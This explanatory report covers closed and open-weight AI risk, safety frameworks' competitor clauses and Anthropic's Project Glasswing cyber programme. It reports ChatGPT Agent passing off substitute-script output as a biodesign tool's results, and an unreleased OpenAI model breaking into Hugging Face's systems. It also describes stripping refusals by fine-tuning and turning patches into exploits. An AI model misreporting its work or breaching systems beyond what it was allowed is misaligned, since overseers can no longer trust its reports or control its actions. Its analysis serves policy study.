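# Near-frontier open-weight models and the limits of closed developers' safety claims

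## Inability findings, safeguard claims and downloadable models

Companies release large AI models mainly as closed or open-weight models. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model's weights are on the internet for anyone to download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

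Suppose a person with some training in biology asks a closed model how to grow a dangerous virus, and the model refuses. A model of similar ability is free to download, and someone has already removed its refusals. The closed developer's protections worked in the sense that its own product gave no help. But the developer can't determine by testing its own product whether the person is any further from having a virus. How much one company's statement that its model is safe still shows about the risk from AI as a whole depends largely on what kind of statement it is.

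### Two ways to call a model safe

An inability finding is a conclusion, by a developer or an outside evaluator, that a model lacks the ability to add seriously to a given harm. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) contains an example. The company had defined "critical capability levels", points at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm without protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them, and the company concluded that the model was unlikely to pose such a risk. A safeguard claim is that a model may well have the ability, but protections keep people from misusing it.

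*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding standard for arguments from inability, which must hold in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways people could cause a catastrophe with the model if nothing restricted it, for instance if its developer had published it. The team then picks proxy tasks that anyone following those plans would need to be able to do, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on them. The model must still fail. The weak point is that the red team has to be roughly as inventive as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, since somebody may later build better software around the model.

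Developers were expected to argue for as long as they could that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and then to rely on restrictions around the models and on the models' trained good behaviour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise forecast that once systems cross the capability thresholds, developers will have to argue that nobody will use the dangerous abilities.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than the baseline it had used for every earlier model (Anthropic, *Activating ASL3 protections*). A model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic science background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below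 this threshold for baseline protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

The new protections were mostly outside the model itself. Separate language models, called classifiers, check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Slower monitoring afterwards looks for what they missed. A bounty programme pays people who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the protections, and Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences against new ones within days to weeks.

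OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High as the level at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had warned that OpenAI expected coming models to reach that level, though its o3 model was still below it. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company reasoned that recent gains, though each looked minor alone, could together bring a model to the High level. It took the same precaution with GPT-5.

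By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined them, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, lists the four cases and is sceptical of both the new safeguard claims and the earlier inability claims. It argues that the companies said the previous generation of models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-pro) lacked dangerous abilities without showing it. If that is right, some of the old inability findings were weaker than they looked, and the change in 2025 was partly due to companies becoming more candid.

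### What publishing the weights removes

Nearly all of the safeguards just described run on the developer's side. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to them when the weights are public. An input or output filter is a separate program, so people running the model on their own hardware can leave it out. There is also no central monitoring of prompts, no identity check and no account to ban.

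Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete their copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, notes that this stops many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find the file elsewhere.

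The model's training to refuse does travel with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call this safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. They add that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. An attacker can get the model itself to write those examples by prompting it in the right way. Only one skilled team needs to remove a model's safety training, because it can then upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

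OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how much ChatGPT Agent's safety depends on filters and monitors outside the model. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, the model's training alone produced a safe answer about 88% of the time, leaving the filters and monitors to deal with the rest. If the weights were published, those outer layers would be gone, and the trained behavior would last only until someone removed it by fine-tuning.

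The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a protection that survives publication fairly well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it as ten times as effective as later defences at preventing harmful fine-tuning. Results vary, though, and Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. Filtering lasts because it reduces what the model can do, so a developer who relies on it is making an inability finding and has to support it as one.

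An open-weight developer loses most control over a model once it releases the weights, so its remaining choices come before release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the full weights last. Closed developers face the same loss of control if their weights are stolen. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls around Claude Opus 4's weights, because anyone who obtained the weights could use the model without its protections. A safeguard claim about a closed model therefore also depends on nobody having stolen the weights.

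### Marginal risk, absolute risk and uplift

If a third fireworks shop opens in a town that already has two, some of its rockets will burn people. The shop's absolute risk includes every injury its rockets could cause, whatever the other shops sell. Its marginal risk includes only the injuries that would not have happened without it. These may be close to zero, because most of its customers would otherwise have bought rockets from the other two shops. But compared with a town that has no fireworks at all, the shop's marginal risk is large. The situation used for comparison is called the baseline, and the size of the marginal risk depends mostly on which baseline is chosen.

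For AI models, absolute risk is the total risk a model carries whatever else is available, and marginal risk is what its release adds to a stated baseline. The same choice of baseline comes up for a single user. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task thanks to a model:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2% chance of success using books and a search engine, 10% using a free open-weight model, and 11% using a closed model with its safeguards off. The closed model's uplift is nine percentage points measured against a baseline without AI, but one point if the baseline includes the open-weight model.

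Developers' policies have mostly measured a model's added risk against older technology. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology, which measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of such policies, found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies have begun to measure added risk against their competitors' models.

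The meaning of an inability finding depends on its baseline. A model that adds little to the tools available in 2021 poses low absolute risk. Its marginal risk is usually low too, because it will add little to today's wider range of tools unless it makes a newer one easier to use. If the baseline instead includes every model already released, even a very capable model may add little, so the finding doesn't establish that absolute risk is low.

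### Why an inability finding carries over and a safeguard claim does not

If evaluators establish that the strongest model in the world cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, weaker models presumably can't either. This follows if the weaker models are no more capable in this field than the strongest one. One company's test can then cover the whole market, including models that the evaluators never saw and whose developers have no safeguards.

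Unlike an inability finding, a safeguard claim does not extend to downloadable models. Anthropic's classifiers monitor the traffic of Anthropic's own models, so however well they work, they cannot prevent misuse of an open-weight model on someone's laptop. But the claim also concedes that the closed model may have a dangerous ability. If the strongest closed model may have it, open-weight models some months behind may soon have it too.

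Until spring 2025, inability findings about the leading closed models, to the extent they were sound, also applied to every weaker model. The last such findings were for models around the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't apply to an open-weight model stronger than those. This gap would remain even if every new safeguard worked perfectly.

The inference holds only if testing drew out the strongest model's full ability and if abilities rise together, so that a model that is weaker overall is also weaker in the field that matters.

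It is hard to bring out a model's full ability in tests. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or better surrounding software could bring out more. It does test versions trained not to refuse, which removes one source of error. But anyone can retrain the weaker model in this comparison, so *a*(W) means its ability after a determined attacker has fine-tuned it. Unless evaluators have worked equally hard to bring out the strongest model's ability, the two sides of the inequality measure different things. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

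Abilities in different fields tend to rise together, but a ranking of models in one field need not hold in another. For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology but not its small model o4-mini, yet o4-mini got further unaided in one simulated break-in across two linked machines. The reversal is small, since neither model completed the task and OpenAI saw minimal difference between the models in cyberattack generally.

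The inference is less reliable for a model that is weak overall but strong in one field. The clearest cases are specialised biological tools, which developers train on biological data instead of general text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a briefing on the expert report of the same name, puts the share of high-performing tools of this kind with potential for misuse at 23%. A protein-design program would do badly on a general test of reasoning or coding, and no finding about a chatbot covers it. Testers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked ChatGPT Agent to generate protein sequences with a biodesign tool. The agent failed to install or run the tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's results. The test is evidence of the agent's limits in July 2025, but it did not measure what the tool can do for a person who manages to install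 it.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a mid-level open-weight language model on virology. Whether the strongest model's failure on a task implies that this model would also fail depends on how evaluators tested the strongest model. If they fine-tuned it on comparable material and it still failed, there is little reason to expect a weaker model of the same general type to succeed. If they only prompted it, the fine-tuned weaker model may well do better. Thorough testing can therefore make up for some of the unevenness in models' abilities across fields, at least among language models.

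Filtered training data creates the opposite problem. The strongest model may fail a biology test because its developer excluded the relevant papers from its training data, while a weaker model trained on them passes. The inability finding may be sound, but it applies only to the model tested, much as a classifier covers only the model it is deployed with.

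## The view that safeguards add little once a comparable model is free

Once a comparable open-weight model is free, a closed developer may barely change anyone's risk by strengthening or weakening the safeguards on its own model. GovAI considers this from the company's side and asks why it should pay for protections that leave the world about as dangerous as before.

An attacker needs only one tool that works. If five chatbots refuse to write a phishing email but a sixth writes it, the attacker can still send it. So the harm people can do depends on the best tool they can get. If a free model with its refusals removed is about as good as the closed one, attackers already have that tool, and making the closed model's filter stricter or looser doesn't change what they can do.

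For an attacker who uses whichever single model works best, the effect is easy to calculate:

benefit of safeguards = max(*c*, *o*) − max(*g*, *o*)

Here *c* is the chance of success with the closed model unguarded, *g* the chance with its safeguards on, and *o* the chance with the free open-weight model. If the free model is at least as good as the closed one, the safeguards add no benefit. If the closed model is better, the benefit is at most *c* − *o*, however good the safeguards are. For the novice in the invented example above, perfect safeguards would lower the chance of success by one percentage point, or by nine if no open-weight model existed. The formula assumes that attackers know about the free model, can run it, and gain nothing by combining it with the closed one.

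The view also depends on a comparable free model existing. OpenAI has given some reason to expect one, writing in a cybersecurity action plan that the most advanced cyber abilities are unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, since techniques spread and competitors adapt.

Safeguards also get in the way of people with good reasons to ask. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and so need a model without safety filters. They add that looking for flaws in software is not necessarily misuse. A company checking its own code may send much the same requests as a criminal, so a filter that stops attackers will probably stop some defenders too. Developers also spend money on safeguards and lose time to competitors.

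Safeguards burden legitimate users while barely affecting attackers only if legitimate users find it harder to switch to the free model. If attackers can switch easily, so can a researcher whose request the filter blocked, and the safeguards then place little burden on the researcher either. Switching may be harder for a hospital or a bank that allows only approved software, but people who make this argument need to show that it is.

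People who accept the argument can still try to prevent harm by working on the later steps of an attack, which are often the same whichever model the attacker used. For example, an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) recommended aiming some interventions at choke points of this kind.

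### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

Kapoor and Bommasani's February 2024 paper has 25 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits. At the time, the US government was preparing a report on the benefits and risks of open models, and several studies had warned that such models would help people make bioweapons, run scams or spread disinformation. The authors objected that these studies mostly failed to show what open models added. For instance, an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet.

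They set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, with closed models, older technology or something else as the baseline. One of their worked examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
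3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Defenders run similar tools on their own software, arrange protections in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk. Language models can help defenders too, for example by letting fuzzers cover more of a program.
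6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low. They were judging the models of early 2024, and models have since become far better at hacking.

For fake intimate images, the authors reached the opposite conclusion and found considerable marginal risk from open models. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open image model lets someone with no particular skill produce sexualised pictures of a specific person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. Even if every future model had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing the ones already released. The authors therefore looked for defences that work after a model's release, such as taking down the images and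 the specialised models people build to make them. This is close to the best possible example for the redundancy argument, since guarding a closed image generator does little here, but it is also the paper's clearest case of harm from publishing weights.

The authors applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, although on its own it doesn't show that open models increase the risk. But a lack of good evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is low, as it would have to be for safeguards to be redundant. The authors also did not offer the framework as a complete rule for releases. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

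Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds when closed models and search engines already exist. Companies later applied the same comparison to their own closed models, asking how much risk weaker safeguards would add when a rival's model is already available. A company making this comparison has a financial interest in the result, because it would save money if the added risk were very small.

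### How companies wrote the comparison into policy

In October 2025 GovAI counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the wording GovAI collected.

| Framework | What the comparison can change | Test or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards required in the capability area concerned | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards; the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk; OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support this |
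| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Required safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and so poses a serious risk; Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Recommended security for model weights | Publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security |
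| Meta, version 1 (February 2025) | Whether a model counts as critical | The threat scenario would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | The model's capability rating | Uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Whether a model crosses a threshold | Material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search |

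A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses let the companies lower them because of a rival. OpenAI uses one baseline to decide whether a model crosses a threshold and another to decide whether its safeguards can be lowered. Its High threshold in biology keeps the 2021 baseline, so a free open-weight model cannot stop a closed one from counting as High. It can only affect how strong the closed model's safeguards have to be.

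OpenAI added the clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This summary oversimplifies the clause, which covers how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards and still requires some.

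OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival in order to avoid a race to the bottom. This would have some effect between two closed developers, since neither could undercut the other if both followed the rule. It has almost no effect when the rival is an open-weight model, because anyone can remove that model's safeguards, and nearly any filter is then more protective. In that case OpenAI is constrained mainly by its condition about not meaningfully increasing overall risk, which GovAI doubts companies can judge reliably.

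Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Version 2.2 kept the wider clause, but has no counterpart to OpenAI's rule about staying ahead of the rival.

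The argument requires a comparable tool that attackers can get, but both clauses also cover cases where they can't get one. OpenAI's clause also covers a rival that has developed a system without releasing it, and Anthropic's covers a rival that is only on track to pass a threshold. Outsiders can't use either rival's model unless somebody steals it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should exclude such cases, but Anthropic simply assumes in its text that the added risk would be small.

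Google DeepMind's clause is mainly about theft. Thieves have little reason to steal weights if they can download similar ones. In February 2025 the company had gone further, saying its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but still maintains that some protections work for society only if all relevant developers provide them. According to GovAI, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when they set security levels. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

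Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with what is already available when they decide whether it is dangerous at all. The model may therefore never trigger a safeguard, which leaves the company none to lower. Meta's "uniquely enable" test was the most extreme. If two models could each guide a group through the same attack, then on a literal reading neither would be critical, because the group could use the other one instead. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice. Microsoft expressly includes open-weight models in its comparison, while Amazon's wording leaves open whether other AI models count.

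### What became of the clauses

Meta replaced its test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main question is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in it. Two equally capable models can both be material factors, so a model no longer passes by definition because a comparable one is free. Meta kept the old phrase in part of its definition of a critical model, for cases where it cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

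Meta also relaxed the consequences of a high or critical risk rating. Under the first version, Meta would stop developing a model rated critical and would not release one rated high. It may now proceed in either case once it has shown that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The new framework has two conflicting baselines. It covers only catastrophes that people cannot already cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so a free chatbot doesn't count as an existing tool. But it defines uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that may use existing AI models. If that group has a free model as good as the one being tested, the study will find little or no uplift, which would support the argument that safeguards are redundant.

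When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the clause about lowering safeguards but relied more on the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that overall risk depends on many developers, and that the world could end up less safe if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections. The company therefore separates what it expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone.

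This change made Anthropic's commitment on biological weapons firmer. Under the old clause, it could in principle have lowered its ASL-3 protections because of a rival. It now undertakes to maintain or improve them, and this is one of its plans that don't depend on other companies, so on paper a free model as good as Claude would not change the commitment. The threshold for helping well-resourced teams develop novel weapons also has a fixed baseline. The policy's example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

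Competitors matter more to Anthropic's decisions about whether to go ahead at all. The company may rely partly on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain in a risk report how its abilities and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. The policy's appendix on competitors contains only commitments to be more careful. For example, if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own highly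 capable models until it matches those competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI was milder in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

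OpenAI kept its clause for longer. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming model Astra seemed close to Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applied the existing framework and concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

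The redundancy argument does not apply to some of the safeguards that OpenAI added that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring of the company's most capable training runs requires about 20% extra computing. The monitoring is meant to catch OpenAI's own models misbehaving, and the availability of a free model does not reduce that danger.

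No company is publicly known to have lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses, and OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge doing so. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with existing open-weight models, but it also judged that gpt-oss fell short of High, so there were no High-level safeguards to lower. For Astra, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic says in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and less careful ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

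Comparisons with open-weight models are harder to detect when they are made inside a risk assessment. If Microsoft gave a model a lower rating because open-weight models already offered similar help, outsiders might see only an ordinary finding that the model lacked a dangerous capability.

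## The view that guarding the strongest models buys time

The argument that safeguards on closed models are redundant applies only once a comparable open-weight model exists. Until then, safeguards on the strongest closed model keep its most dangerous abilities from people who have no other way to get them, and defenders can use that time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this interval "a preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that open-weight models trail the strongest closed models in cyberattack ability by four to seven months.

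Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model could help criminals break into 100 companies through flaws in their software, and that the companies need four months to fix those flaws. If anyone can download the model at once, the criminals break into many of the companies before they fix the flaws. If only guarded copies exist for the first six months, the companies can fix the flaws in time. But if the companies do nothing, the criminals break into the same 100 companies six months later.

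Safeguards meant to buy time only have to hold until an open-weight model matches the closed one, provided nobody steals the closed model's weights first. To use that time well, defenders need tools that attackers lack. A filter that refuses everyone's hacking requests delays attackers but gives defenders no such tools, so the developer has to exempt some users from it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could, on its own, write sophisticated exploits, which are programs that use flaws in other software to break in. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their code. It kept the model from the public because, according to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough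 to prevent severe misuse.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The terms of release were apparently still unsettled on 23 June, when Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was debating them.

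Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. The following month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that similarly capable models "have now arrived". If they are right about GLM-5.3, the head start lasted less than five months. It ended less than three months after Anthropic forecast that many companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months, although GLM-5.3 came from only one company.

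### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla's engineers, explains that some of the bugs were useful only to an attacker who had already got partway into a computer through another flaw.

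Anthropic's update gave the total number of flaws its partners had found but not the number they had fixed. Public records suggest that large software makers fixed many. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 big organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, published each month. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was about 490, and the count rose to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix for it, so many of these flaws had probably been fixed. Glasswing was only one cause of the rise, since OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak and, according to Epoch AI, more people were looking for bugs.

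Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's dashboard. By early September, just after GLM-5.3 came out, the dashboard showed 421 patches. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches.

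The project's main critic, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Garrity used Anthropic's rarely updated public ledger, which lists individual flaws but covers only a fifth of the findings. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same two months, so fixing had probably not stalled as badly as the ledger suggests. But outsiders can check the ledger's entries, while they mostly have to trust the dashboard. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and some of those reports were false alarms.

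### How much a few months can do for software

Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source code took two weeks to patch on average. For recent Firefox fixes, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public code and the release that contained it. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes another seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of the office computers that use it, and a forced restart comes on day 11. These figures come from different products, but together they suggest that a well-run software maker can protect users within about six weeks of confirming a flaw, which is well within a lag of four to seven months.

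Many organisations are slower to patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often test a patch first in case it crashes something, and that many patches require taking a system offline. Xiao and colleagues say business software typically takes many weeks or months to patch. Factory control systems and medical devices may have to wait for a fixed maintenance date or for the manufacturer.

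The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). At that pace, roughly 1,000 a month since the project's launch, the rest would take nearly two years, several times the lag. Companies can fix their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

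Patching also creates a danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not installed it is exposed. This mattered less when experts needed weeks to write an exploit from a patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in under an hour, and it produced working exploits for 8 of the 18 patches that Xiao and colleagues tried. Attackers have become faster too. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attackers exploiting one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under 10 hours.

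By October an open-weight model could do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of a report by Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user visited a web page. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preparation and early tests, so a beginner might not have been able to repeat the work for $1,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

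Firefox was one of Glasswing's best results, and Mozilla ships updates about once a week, but Firefox users were still exposed in every version the team tried. Fixing old flaws during the head start did not protect them in the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, which recurs with each new fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster. Developers can make changes like these in a few months, and unlike a single patch, such changes keep helping after the free model arrives.

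The results also show why it matters whether flaws are patched before or after a model that can turn patches into exploits becomes freely available. While only a few trusted organisations have such a model, a maintainer can publish a fix at fairly low risk. Once anyone can get one, an attacker with about $1,000 and a working setup could turn the fix into an exploit before users install it. Most of the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan had no patch by the end of August, so maintainers will have to fix the real ones at this higher risk.

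### How much a few months can do in biology

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology may be different. Defence in biology is certainly different, because people's immune systems can't be updated the way software can. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often suggest the repair, and an update can then reach millions of computers in days.

DNA-synthesis screening is the defence closest to a software fix, because a single company can tighten its checks within weeks. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening works well only if nearly all suppliers do it. That requires rules, which have been slow to come. The US government first published guidance for suppliers in 2010. In 2024 it told federally funded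 researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, with about a year's notice, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite.

Developing a vaccine takes longer than a typical lag, even when everything goes well. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine that December. Those eleven months were a record, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Vaccine makers can't finish a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen yet, though they can prepare general methods and factories.

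Air filtration works against any airborne germ, including an unknown one. A school can buy portable filters in a few weeks, but refitting the ventilation in a country's offices, schools and hospitals would take years.

A six-month lead is therefore long enough to improve checks at willing DNA suppliers or to stockpile filters, but too short for most other preparations. Any head start in biology also began some time ago, since in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its own model would give dangerous help. The best reason to guard a closed model in this field may be the delay itself, because a pandemic is less likely in each month that a would-be attacker gets no serious help, even if nobody uses the time to prepare.

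### Unused time and excluded defenders

Critics of Glasswing say that defenders have wasted much of the extra time, and that the project has made some of their work harder. Exaggerated reports take up time that could be spent on real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

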